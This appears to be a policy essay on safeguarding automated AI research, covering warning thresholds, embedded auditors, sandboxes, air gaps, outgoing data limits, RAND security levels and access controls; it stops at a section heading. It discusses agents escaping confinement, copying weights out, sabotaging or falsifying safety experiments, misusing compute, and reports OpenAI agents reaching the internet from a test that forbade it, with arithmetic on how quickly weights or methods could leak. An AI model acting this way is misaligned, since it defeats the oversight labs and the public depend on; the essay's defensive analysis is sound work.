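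Requiring two measures to agree reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real jump. Suppose each measure has a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real jump, and the errors are independent. If both must indicate a jump, the chance of a false alarm falls to 1%, but the chance of a miss rises to 36%. If either is enough, the chance of a false alarm rises to 19% and the chance of a miss falls to 4%. Real measures often share flaws, so the improvement from combining them would be smaller.

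How much evidence a lab should require before acting depends on the action. An extra test or a call to an outside evaluator costs little, so a single warning sign should be enough. Stopping a large training run is expensive, and a lab that did it several times without cause might stop taking the alarm seriously. In that case, it is worth waiting for a second measure or a quick review by people who know the system, provided the lab doesn't expand the model's access in the meantime.

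### Fixed thresholds or expert judgement

A fixed threshold is attractive because people choose it before they have a reason to want a particular answer. Once a promising model exists, delay costs money and a competitor may be close behind. Staff can nearly always find a reason to discount an awkward result.

A precise threshold can fail to track the danger it was meant to measure. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher, interviewed by Field and colleagues, who worried that the more concrete a red line is, the less connected it becomes to an intelligence explosion. For example, a threshold of 50% of work led by Claude on Anthropic's index would be easy to check, but Claude might reach it by leading thousands of routine tasks while people still made every discovery that mattered. Claude might also lead only a fifth of the work, but that fifth could include the part that had been slowing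 the rest.

Experts can take account of such differences, but they can also disagree. Anthropic and METR disagreed over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress, and members of METR's team were divided too. If a halt had required consensus, the research would have continued throughout the dispute.

A reasonable arrangement would start a review when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold, and let reviewers decide the outcome after examining the evidence. The lab would commit in advance to a deadline, and to a restriction that takes effect if the reviewers can't agree by then, so that they can't postpone the decision indefinitely. This still requires reviewers whom the lab can't easily overrule, and in most cases today the lab chooses them.

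### Self-reporting and auditors inside the labs

Labs know their own systems best and can report quickly, but they also decide what to measure, what to publish and how to describe it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect labs to report good test results readily and to omit weak ones or report them selectively. A standard reporting format would make that harder, but an outsider still couldn't tell whether a lab had classified its tasks honestly.

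Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that they would have access to processes, systems and data comparable to what employees have. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that they would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measures. METR's investigation was a separate project, but McCandlish cited it as evidence that outside evaluators are useful.

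An embedded auditor could watch an indicator change from week to week instead of waiting for a report. The auditor could also ask why a score had risen, check which harness the lab had used and talk to researchers who disagreed with management. Chan and colleagues compare this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants. They suggest that governments consider requiring such auditors at some labs, or an independent evaluation before a lab uses a new model internally.

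Auditors could also test whether people still understand the research they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a recent piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without AI assistance. Together, those people would need to know the design and the code's behavior thoroughly and understand the results well. They would not be expected to explain why a model does everything it does, because no one in the field can.

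A team that failed the audit would have to stop developing that work, and any release that depended on it, until it had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything. This gives a definite trigger for acting on a problem that productivity figures miss. But a team could understand every experiment and still produce a capability jump, so the audits would have to supplement the other measures. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes such a test a condition for continuing development.

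Having access to a lab does not make auditors independent of it. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but labs supply the access and computing credits it uses. Anthropic's redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration it had found. The size of a speed-up reveals much less about how to reproduce it than the causes do. Even if the causes have to stay secret, a lab could let auditors publish the size, or give it to a government, without asking permission each time.

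## Isolating the machines that run automated research

A warning of a capability jump is most useful while the new system and its discoveries are still inside the lab. To keep them there, isolation has to stop the weights and research results from leaving and stop agents from acting on outside systems.

Model weights, research results and agents' actions outside the system call for different barriers, largely because of size. The American research organisation RAND (2024) noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the weights of leading models already took up terabytes (trillions of bytes). Such a file is slow to copy, while a research result may take up only a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a stolen method, unlike stolen weights, gives a competitor no model to run, but could improve every model the competitor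 trains afterwards. Agents can also do harm outside the system without taking anything with them, and a connection and a few short commands could be enough to do it.

Material brought in from outside is also a risk. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for labs that expect attacks by the most capable states. It warns that incoming data or code may contain something designed to make a model misbehave, much as a bought component may arrive already tampered with.

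### Software barriers around the agent

An agent's model and its tools usually run on different machines. The model's weights are on servers with AI chips, which receive text and send text back. The sandbox goes around the tools, such as the program that runs the agent's code. The lab passes in a task, some files and the model's commands, and takes out finished code or test results. If the agent deletes the wrong folder or starts a program that won't stop, the damage stays inside the sandbox. But a sandbox is also software and can have flaws, and it doesn't protect weights that are on another machine.

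The lab can also run each task on a fresh virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, and delete it afterwards. This doesn't change what can pass in or out, but an agent can't leave altered settings behind for the next one, and an intruder who gets into one run loses access when it ends. Deleting the machine doesn't undo anything the agent did elsewhere during the run, and a fault can survive in the code the lab keeps. Deletion also destroys evidence, so the lab needs to send a log of the agent's actions to a separate machine while the task runs.

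Minimal permissions limit what an agent can reach from its sandbox. An agent tuning a training program would get that program, a sample of data and a fixed number of chips, and it could change nothing else. This limits the damage any one agent can do and makes it harder for an agent to collect results from across the lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an internal coding assistant with broad access might reveal restricted work to staff who aren't allowed to see it. But agents often need broad access to be useful. The Claude agent that found out why training jobs were crashing needed access to the cluster, and an agent can misuse even the permissions it needs.

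Many tasks also require something from outside, such as a software library. A monitored gateway lets agents contact a short list of approved destinations and blocks all others, which greatly reduces the number of outside systems an agent could attack. The gateway also records outgoing requests and incoming files, so staff can search the record after an incident. But every approved destination is still a connection to the outside, and a flaw in the gateway exposes whatever is behind it. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a test that was not supposed to allow it.

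### The arithmetic of an outgoing data limit

A limit on outgoing data caps the number of bits per second that can leave through a boundary. Data can still come in at full speed, and any data can go out, but only slowly. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit around the weights, so that it still holds if an attack goes unnoticed or other defences fail.

A model with one trillion parameters, or individual weights, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte. At a limit of 1 megabit per second, copying the file takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The table gives the times for two other limits and two smaller files.

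| Outgoing limit | Whole model (1 terabyte) | Reduced copy (100 gigabytes) | Description of a new training method (100 kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | under a thousandth of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days | 0.8 seconds |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 29 years | 15 minutes |

The bottom row uses an example limit that RAND suggests, under which less than 1% of the weights could leave in a year. The middle column follows RAND's recommendation to treat a model as at least ten times smaller than its file, because a thief could store each parameter in only four bits and still have a model that works well, and part of a model might be dangerous without the rest. At 1 megabit per second, this shortens the time needed to steal the model from three months to nine days, so a lab that relied on the full file size would badly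 overestimate how long it had to notice a theft.

No usable limit on outgoing data can keep ideas from leaking. Even at 400 kilobytes per hour, the description of a new training method gets out in 15 minutes. To hold it back for 93 days, the lab would have to cut the limit to 0.1 bits per second, and its agents could then report almost nothing.

The limit also has to apply to all outgoing traffic combined. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August. If each had its own allowance of 400 kilobytes per hour, together they could send out a terabyte in three and a half days.

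Some kinds of work fit under such a limit more easily than others. OpenAI could generate ten trillion tokens a day, which is about 40 terabytes of text at roughly four bytes a token. That is 40 times the size of the example model, so a strict limit is impossible for a service with that many customers. Research needs much less, though it could still exceed a very strict limit. If 30,000 agents ran around the clock and each produced 500,000 tokens every eight hours, their output would be about 180 gigabytes a day, while a limit of 1 megabit per second allows about 11 gigabytes.

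A lab would therefore have to keep about 94% of that text inside the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning, sending out combined results, or sending out only a high-level plan that a less capable model outside would carry out. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some thinking they would hardly affect legitimate use and others thinking they would be ineffective and very disruptive. On these figures, a limit looks workable for internal research if the lab designs its agents around it, but not for a large public service.

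### One-way links, air gaps and walls

A one-way link is hardware that can carry data in only one direction. An inward link lets the lab deliver software and data, but nothing can leave through it. This protects weights and research results and prevents agents from using the link to send commands to outside systems, though the link can still deliver harmful data. An outward link lets monitoring records leave and blocks instructions from coming in, but it can also carry secrets out. Research needs traffic in both directions, so a lab has to combine links. RAND describes a server with one connection that only accepts code and data and another that returns results under a strict limit.

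An air gap removes all connections to outside networks. RAND judged in 2024 that standard products and methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. This is the main argument for an air gap at the highest level of security. Software and data are screened in a separate area, then carried in on drives. Approved results go out the same way. Remote attackers have no direct route in, and agents have no direct route to outside systems. However, people, drives and new equipment still cross the gap, and agents can still damage anything on their side of it.

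In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the isolated network can join several data centres and offices through encrypted links, each with two encryption devices from different suppliers. It contains smaller, stricter networks called weight enclaves, which hold the most capable models. The code that agents write for experiments runs outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges, because people have not fully reviewed it. The draft leaves open whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by the most capable states. If they can't, the lab will have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives.

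For physical security, the draft calls for rooms with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows except where safety rules require them, shielding against radio signals, and entrances with two interlocking doors. Only vetted people and inspected equipment may enter, and only people and approved drives may leave. These measures make it harder to steal machines, plant devices or reconstruct data from the electrical signals that equipment gives off, but they don't stop someone with legitimate access from remembering what was on a screen. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues disagreed about the most elaborate precautions. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the cost, while most with an intelligence background considered them essential against states.

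### RAND's five security levels

Labs and governments need a way to specify how much protection is enough. The commonly used scale comes from a 2024 RAND report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts in security and AI. The scale defines each level by the most capable attacker that a lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop | Examples of measures added |
|---|---|---|
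| 1 | Amateurs | A second login check, firewalls and antivirus software |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, which staff can use but not easily copy |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage for the weights and hardware limits on output |
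| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network with strict limits on any connection |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. Extra layers on one route can't make up for a gap on another, so eight layers around the main copy achieve little if a second copy is on a poorly protected server.

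The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and disagreed most about the top two. Some thought the measures at level 3 would be enough against any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are therefore a useful shared vocabulary, but the upper ones are informed guesses that nobody has tested against the attackers they describe.

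RAND designed its security scale for model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since adapted it to research methods, which they consider extremely difficult and possibly infeasible to isolate completely, because methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A lab could therefore reach level 4 for its weights while its methods remained at level 2. That would be a serious gap for an automated research system, since the methods may be the most valuable thing it produces.

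### How close labs are to the highest level

RAND said in 2024 that security level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. In March 2025, a group of security specialists founded the SL5 Task Force, which *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes as an effort to give US labs the option of reaching that level. The group says that current best practice at labs still falls short of level 5 and that, without a change of course, research automation will probably reach critical thresholds before labs reach level 5.

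Thiergart and colleagues drafted a standard to try to close this gap. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they and their employers don't necessarily endorse all of it. The standard covers the measures that take longest to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips, and is meant to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. A lab that had prepared could then switch to level 5 within six months. OpenAI wants an AI researcher by March 2028, so automated research could come first even if both projects keep to schedule.

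If research moved ten times as fast as it does today, the six months needed to switch over would bring as much progress as five years do now. The lab would therefore have to decide to switch well before the jump it was guarding against.

Outsiders have little evidence of what security level labs have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, which would break a rule that RAND sets at level 2. The speaker expects this to become less common. One such copy doesn't establish a lab's overall level, but it would let a thief steal the weights without breaking into the better-protected servers.

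The draft also focuses mainly on human attackers. Thiergart and colleagues count AI systems that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat, and they expect defences against states to help against them. But this version includes no measures designed specifically for such systems. A lab could meet every requirement and still lack a good way to notice its own agents sabotaging experiments inside the isolated network.

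Several proposals now focus on building systems that people can test. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and try them in a government facility. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends a small pilot to find out whether advanced security for running models is feasible and what it costs. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a larger national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. A pilot seems the most useful first step, because experts' disagreements about cost and effectiveness are hard to settle without a working system.

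### What isolation costs

Automated research needs very large clusters, and isolation makes these harder to share. Under the draft standard, each weight enclave must be in a single facility and can't have direct network connections to other enclaves. Training one model across several sites normally requires the chips to exchange large amounts of data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues say such training may be infeasible under their rules. They mention one speculative alternative, in which sites train separately and exchange their updates once a day on physical drives.

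The draft calls for AI chips that can protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer they are attached to. Current commercial chips don't fully do this, and the features take years to develop, so a lab has to persuade chip makers to include them long before it needs them.

Isolated agents would also have to wait for outside software and data. Under the draft, all incoming data would go to a separate area for automated screening, and people would review what the screening flags. According to the draft, no known screening method is good enough against sophisticated attackers, so the lab would accept the delay without getting reliable protection. Stricter screening would flag more harmless data, adding to the work of human reviewers, who are already a bottleneck for AI-written code at Anthropic.

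To keep research fast, the draft lets agents run unreviewed experiments outside the weight enclaves. This works well for small experiments, but any experiment that trains or modifies one of the most capable models has to run inside an enclave, where only tested and approved code can run and nobody can write code interactively. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, as one side of the debate about computing power believes, more and more of the important work will fall under the rules that slow research the most.

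The same restrictions also hinder safety research. Researchers who study a model's internal workings often need to read its weights and the results of its intermediate calculations. RAND found that popular software for this purpose gives full access to the weights, which RAND's level 3 rules for ordinary interfaces forbid. As an alternative, RAND suggests a sealed room where engineers can run any code on a machine with no outside connection but can't bring in or remove electronic storage. This gives safety researchers the freedom they need, but it is expensive and hard to extend to a large team.

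Outside evaluators would face even more obstacles. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks even without an air gap. In a facility built to the draft standard, visitors without the highest internal clearance would need a constant escort, and they would need approval for their own testing software before using it on the most capable models. The lab would also control what evidence they could take away. Chan and colleagues recommend both isolation and independent evaluation, but a lab can do both only if it plans for evaluators from the start, with workspaces, approved tools and an agreed way to send findings out.

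Faults would also take longer to repair. At level 5, RAND puts security ahead of keeping systems running, even if that means refusing to connect an outside device to diagnose a critical failure. Protecting research methods at that level could affect staff even more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. A lab that imposed such conditions might lose researchers, including the security and safety staff it most needed, to a competitor that didn't.

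### Which work could move behind an air gap

Chan and colleagues do not settle which evaluations and deployments should move behind an air gap. The drawbacks of air gaps suggest starting with work that is dangerous, short, and possible without the internet.

Tests of whether a model can break into computers or escape confinement are the clearest candidates for isolation. They have a definite end, and a lab can build imitation targets on an isolated network, so the agents have no direct connection to a real company's systems if something goes wrong. An imitation network is simpler than a real one, so the lab might underestimate what the model could do outside. This limitation is reasonable for the first tests of a new model because, if they give no cause for concern, the lab can later compare the results with more realistic tests.

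The first internal use of a much more capable model is another good candidate for isolation. A small group of agents could spend, say, two weeks working on copies of real research code behind an air gap while staff looked for sabotage and unexpected abilities. The lab's older agents could keep working during the trial. The pressure to skip the trial would be greatest when research was accelerating, because a lab that feared losing its lead would find it hard to hold back its best model for two weeks. Requiring every lab to run the trial would reduce this pressure.

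The case for isolation is strongest when agents train their own successor with little human direction, because a mistake could carry over into later models. But this work could require one of the lab's largest clusters. Thiergart and colleagues designed their network with automated research as a primary use, so they evidently believe a cluster that size can be isolated. A government could not, however, demand this at short notice from a lab that had built nothing suitable.

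Everyday coding is a poor candidate for isolation for now because it depends on outside software, and a service for customers can't run behind an air gap. But if a rule covered only evaluations, a model might spend two weeks in an isolated test and the next six months on a connected network, where it would have far more opportunities to cause harm. Gateways, minimal permissions and data limits would have to provide most of the protection during those months.

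### The people who read the output

An older objection to confining AI systems applies even if every technical barrier works. A confined system is useful only if people read its output and act on it, and those people are a channel to the outside world. They might pass on a research result, use code they haven't fully understood, or come to believe something false because the system argued for it well.

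RAND's sealed room relies on the assumption that memory and paper carry little information. This is surely right for weights. A person reading 250 words, or about 1.5 kilobytes, a minute would need nearly 1,300 years to read a one-terabyte file, let alone remember it. But the same person could read a 100-kilobyte description of a new training method in a little over an hour.

A lab can narrow this channel by accepting only outputs that are easy to check, such as a test score or a proof that a computer can verify. It can also ask several people to review a proposal separately before anyone acts on it. Both methods help, but they remove much of the reason for having an automated researcher, which is to produce more ideas than people could, including ones they had not thought of. As the system becomes more capable, reviewers will find it harder to tell a brilliant suggestion from a harmful one.

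## Restricting access to weights, methods and results

Isolation limits what can cross a boundary, but a lab also has to decide which people and agents inside may use a model or read a result, and what to sell or publish outside. Mistakes about access are more serious for research systems than for most software because a system capable of AI research could keep improving after it leaked, as Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. A thief could also use the system to build stronger models without first recruiting a skilled workforce.

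The thief would still need hardware. Clymer and colleagues describe improvement as taking "little" computing if it needs less than 100 times what leading developers use for training. Only large companies and states could supply an amount near that limit. If rapid improvement turned out to need much less, many more thieves would be dangerous.

### Routes from one lab to another

Research can spread in several ways, and each calls for a different rule.

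| Route | What another developer gains | Rule that addresses it | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights, by people or by agents that copy themselves out | A working model | Few copies, and strict limits on who can reach them | Attacks by the most capable states |
| Publication of the weights | A working model, for everyone | A decision not to publish | Copies that people have already downloaded |
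| Staff who change jobs | Methods, and knowledge of what failed | Access only to the projects a person works on | Memory |
| Papers and talks | Methods and results | Review before publication | Discovery of the same method elsewhere |
| Imitation of a released model's outputs | Some of the model's abilities | Checks on customers and on unusually heavy use | Copying that looks like ordinary use |
| Release of a successor model | A better research assistant | Staged release, with some uses blocked | Permitted uses that also speed up AI research |

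The Institute for Progress, the think tank that published the report by Fist, Khan and colleagues, says that well-resourced, state-backed attackers can already steal model weights and that labs can't prevent it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) adds that nobody can take weights back once they have spread.

Researchers who change employers can take methods with them in memory, without copying a file. Knowing what failed as well as what worked can save the new employer months of experiments. A lab can separate projects to limit how much each person knows, and can forbid disclosure by contract, but researchers will still remember what they learned. Reviewing papers before publication is easier to enforce, but once a product shows that a problem has a solution, competitors will search harder for one.

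Developers can also train a model on the answers of another developer's released model, which is known as distillation. The Institute for Progress says this lets Chinese companies gain abilities with very little computing, because they avoid much of the expensive reinforcement learning used to train the original. A small model learns less from a much larger one, so a chip shortage that keeps a company's models small also limits how much they can learn this way. The institute recommends clearer antitrust rules, so that labs can safely warn each other about suspected copying, and common guidelines for preventing it.

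Blocking a model's dangerous answers doesn't fully stop dangerous capabilities from spreading to other models. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained open models on a safeguarded model's answers about chemistry. The open models also became more capable at dangerous chemistry.

Releasing a successor model spreads progress even if nobody copies it. If the model is good at AI research, competitors can pay to use it for their own research, and the lab selling it can't easily distinguish this use from ordinary programming.

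Access rules cannot prevent independent discovery. The Institute for Progress says training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold each year. At that rate, reproducing a model after two years would take a hundredth of the original computing, so developers with far fewer chips would eventually catch up without stealing anything.

### Protecting the weights

The Institute for Progress wants its proposed government prototype for protecting weights to meet RAND's security level 4 or 5. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would help write the guidelines. The institute cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version.

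In an emergency, a lab could move its most sensitive weights to the pilot facility. The facility would be for running models rather than training them, so it could protect a finished model but couldn't keep a large research programme going. Moving the weights would also put them under the government's physical control, and the lab and the government would need to agree beforehand on who could use them.

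### Controls inside the lab

Tiered access gives staff only the permissions their jobs require. For example, most staff might be allowed to use a new model only through an interface that records their requests, a smaller group might be allowed to change its training, and a handful might be allowed to handle the weights file. AI agents need tiers as well, or an agent could access everything available to the employee who started it. But people who see only one part of a project may miss a danger that is obvious from the whole, so some safety staff need broad access, even though this makes them attractive targets for spies.

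Requiring two people to approve each large training run makes it harder for a rogue employee, or an agent using someone's login, to train a model in secret. The lab has to count related runs together, because otherwise someone could divide a large run into several small ones. It also has to keep the second approval from becoming a formality. Lermen points out that people watching a competent automated process tend to stop checking once the first few outputs are fine.

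Frequent approvals would make this worse. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2025 OpenAI repeated its safety tests whenever effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, doubled. Anthropic did so when it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind when it rose sixfold. If software improved ten times as fast as it does now, a lab that required approval at every doubling would need one about every two weeks instead of every 4.5 months.

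Tracking computing use can reveal a run that nobody approved. The lab records how many chips each approved job should use and for how long, then compares this with actual use. Even small discrepancies matter, because if OpenAI's hardware produced 20 million researcher-days of work each day, as Chan and colleagues consider possible, an unexplained 1% of its computing use would be equivalent to 200,000 researcher-days.

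The records have to come from equipment that the agents can't alter. Records can't show whether an approved job is doing what its description says, so staff also need to inspect some of the work itself, though they could read very little of it. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 full-time researchers could read.

Requiring a formal decision before internal deployment would prevent a new model from being used for research simply because it was available. In a plan for a hypothetical government-run AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse gives this decision to a board of technical experts, which would approve particular research uses. The board would need a supermajority for a newly trained model, but only a simple majority for routine changes, such as a new testing method.

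The plan also sets a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the research. A 30-fold speed-up could require at least 30 times as many hours of human review, and the project could not hire qualified reviewers that quickly. The limit would protect oversight directly, but enforcing it requires measuring the speed-up, which Anthropic and METR have found difficult.

### The four minimum safeguards

After a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and policymaking, Clymer and colleagues narrowed the necessary precautions to four. Researchers from American and Chinese institutions wrote the paper together, which suggests that rivals could agree on at least these four precautions.

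The first two safeguards should be in place by the time agents automate most of a lab's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point at which losing the agents would reduce the lab's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers.

The first safeguard is for staff to thoroughly understand how the lab trains its models, tests them and makes them safe. They should not let AI systems judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. Otherwise an agent could falsify a safety experiment or plant harmful material in training data, and staff might not know enough to notice. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would be one way to check this understanding.

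The second safeguard is a way to detect serious misuse of computing resources by the lab's own agents, such as an unauthorised training run or research on weapons. It has to work even if the agents try to defeat it. If the lab finds suspicious activity, it should restrict the agents' access and, if necessary, shut them down.

Anthropic may already have reached the point where these two safeguards are due. If the fourfold gain its staff reported is right, losing the agents would cut output by three-quarters, while laying off half the staff would cut it by about half. Even if staff overstated the gain, any gain above twofold would mean that losing the agents would cut output more than the layoffs would.

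The third and fourth safeguards should be in place before agents can improve AI systems to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a few people with ordinary technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The third safeguard is for labs to rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. The fourth is security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves from taking critical software.

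Clymer and colleagues give no measurement for this later threshold and call both thresholds communication tools rather than triggers for action. They also say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a lab that waited for clear evidence would probably be late. The four safeguards don't cover release, so a lab could follow all of them and still sell a model that helped every competitor automate its research.

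### Restricted versions of released models

OpenAI began a staged release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to offer less restrictive versions to more users through a programme called Daybreak.

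Anthropic also restricts Claude Mythos 5.1. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, it warned that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to the Institute for Progress, the development of Claude Mythos had also prompted the US government to restrict deployment.

These tiers are meant to give defenders a head start. Through Daybreak and a similar Anthropic programme, Project Glasswing, trusted users can find and repair software flaws before attackers have equally capable models. The US government has a 30-day early access programme. The Institute for Progress wants a larger, three-year effort that would give AI security tools and free computing to the defenders of critical infrastructure. This approach suits software much better than biology, because a software repair can reach many users quickly.

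Access tiers also work better for restricting cyberattacks than for restricting AI research. A lab can train a model to refuse to attack a network, but a request to make a training program faster may come from a student, a hospital or a competing lab. The tiers protect only the version of the model that the lab runs, so someone who stole the weights could remove many of the restrictions.

### How much time restriction buys

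The time freely downloadable models take to match the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how long restricting access delays the spread of capabilities. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

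Other comparisons give similar or longer delays. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, although by then the best closed model scored 9 points higher on the index used. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a delay of about seven months on a test about assembling IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models* presents evidence that public tests understate the gap by almost half, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But some private tests may run open models through outside providers that degrade their performance, which would exaggerate the difference.

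The Institute for Progress also uses a lag of about eight months for Chinese and open models, and so expects Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. A range of three to eight months therefore seems reasonable. That is long enough to repair many software flaws, but much too short to build a vaccine factory or pass most laws.

None of these figures isolates the effect of restriction. Open developers also trail because they have fewer chips, and they would trail further if they couldn't learn from closed models. The estimates start from a closed model's release, so they leave out any months the lab spent using it internally. The delay for a system that a lab never releases could be considerably longer.

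### Why the lag could disappear

A lag in months depends on how fast the follower improves. The table shows how long a follower would need to match today's best model if its pace stayed constant.

| Follower's progress | Four months behind | Eight months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 4 months | 8 months |
| Twice today's pace | 2 months | 4 months |
| Ten times today's pace | 12 days | 24 days |
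| Today's pace, but with stolen weights | As long as the copying takes | As long as the copying takes |

A follower could speed up by automating its own research, perhaps with a model it had bought from the leader. It would probably have fewer chips, so it could run fewer AI researchers. The Institute for Progress estimates that the US has about ten times as much AI computing as China. That advantage might preserve much of the American lead, but it would help less if software improvements mattered more than chips.

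The lag could also grow. Suppose a closed lab reached ten times today's pace while the follower's pace stayed the same. After four months, a four-month lead, measured at today's pace, would have grown to 40 months. Outsiders would then have years to prepare for open models of the same quality, provided nobody stole the weights. They might also have no idea how capable the lab's internal systems had become.

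A government therefore shouldn't count on a four-month delay when scheduling its defences. The estimate is for competitors during a period of fairly steady progress, and a single theft or unexpected discovery could end the delay at once.

### Secrecy and concentration of power

A lab 40 months ahead of everyone else would be dangerous even if its security were perfect. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on governments and companies work only while no one can vastly outthink and outperform the others. People with secret access to a system that far ahead might use it to manipulate important decision-makers. If a government later automated much of its work, anyone trying to seize power would need the cooperation of fewer people. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced coding and research systems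 for internal use, unseen by the public.

Secrecy also hides mistakes. Outside researchers can't find faults in a model they can't test, and employees may hesitate to report faults in a product their jobs depend on.

Clymer and colleagues accept that wider access can strengthen defences and spread power. They still favour caution once models can rapidly develop catastrophic capabilities, until society has proved resilient to catastrophic attacks. This puts the burden of proof on people who want openness. They may never be able to meet it, because nobody can fully demonstrate resilience to an attack that has not happened, so restrictions meant to last a few months could become permanent.

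Most replies to the objection would let more people examine or use the systems without giving them the weights. Auditors inside a lab could examine evidence that the lab won't publish. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to have a budget of at least $84 million a year, station staff in the labs, and report directly to a senior White House or cabinet official. This would help the government find hidden problems, but would do little to limit the power of a government that wanted the systems for itself.

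Giving defenders early access narrows the gap in capability as well as in knowledge. Chan and colleagues would also give citizens and civil society timely access to systems that can help them detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. Much of this access is compatible with strict security because these users don't need to change the models or hold the weights. But access wouldn't help much if a lab or government kept a far more capable system for itself.

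Whistleblowers can reveal what leaders conceal from auditors. California protects employees who reasonably believe that a lab's activities create a catastrophic danger, and a bill in Congress would extend protection nationally. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that the existing federal standard for government projects, a "substantial and specific danger", may be hard to meet when experts disagree about AI risks. The proposed alternative would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Staff would also have a formal channel for dissent. A representative could argue for them anonymously, and the project would have to resolve the complaint.

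Shared control addresses the concentration of power most directly. The board in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan could refuse to let the project train or deploy a model. One precedent is the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can have no more than three of its five members from the same political party. But the proposed board would judge technical safety and leave strategic uses to others, so leaders could still abuse a model that worked as intended. The plan therefore also calls for preparations against an internal coup. To answer the objection fully, a lab would need to share decisions about how to use its best models, as well as whether they are safe.

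Secrecy is also easier to defend for some kinds of information than for others. A report that agents broke their limits, for example, gives a competitor very little that it can use. The Institute for Progress recommends that labs publish much more about automation and its risks, while withholding breakthroughs that foreign competitors lack. It argues that leading American and Chinese labs probably already know most of the general technical measurements.

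### Rules that don't punish caution

One of the Institute for Progress's five policy criteria is that a policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious labs and countries. Access rules can easily violate this criterion. If a restriction applied only after a lab reported a dangerous capability, the lab with the most thorough tests would probably face it first, while a careless competitor with an equally capable model could continue as before. Every lab would then have a reason to test less.

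A rule could instead apply above a set amount of computing, or once an outside body has run the same tests on every leading lab's models. Government prototypes of secure data centres would also help, because a careful lab would not have to bear the full cost of finding out which protections work.

The Institute for Progress also argues that a longer American lead would make it easier for labs to be cautious, since they could move computing power from automated research to safety work. Citing an industry estimate, it says that preventing imitation could add about seven months to the lead over China, and that policy could at best extend the lead to more than two years. But a cautious American lab may worry more about its American competitors, and a national lead wouldn't protect it from them. Requirements for security, approval and internal deployment would have to bind all the leading labs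 at the same time.

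## Isolation failures in 2026 and how long they took to notice

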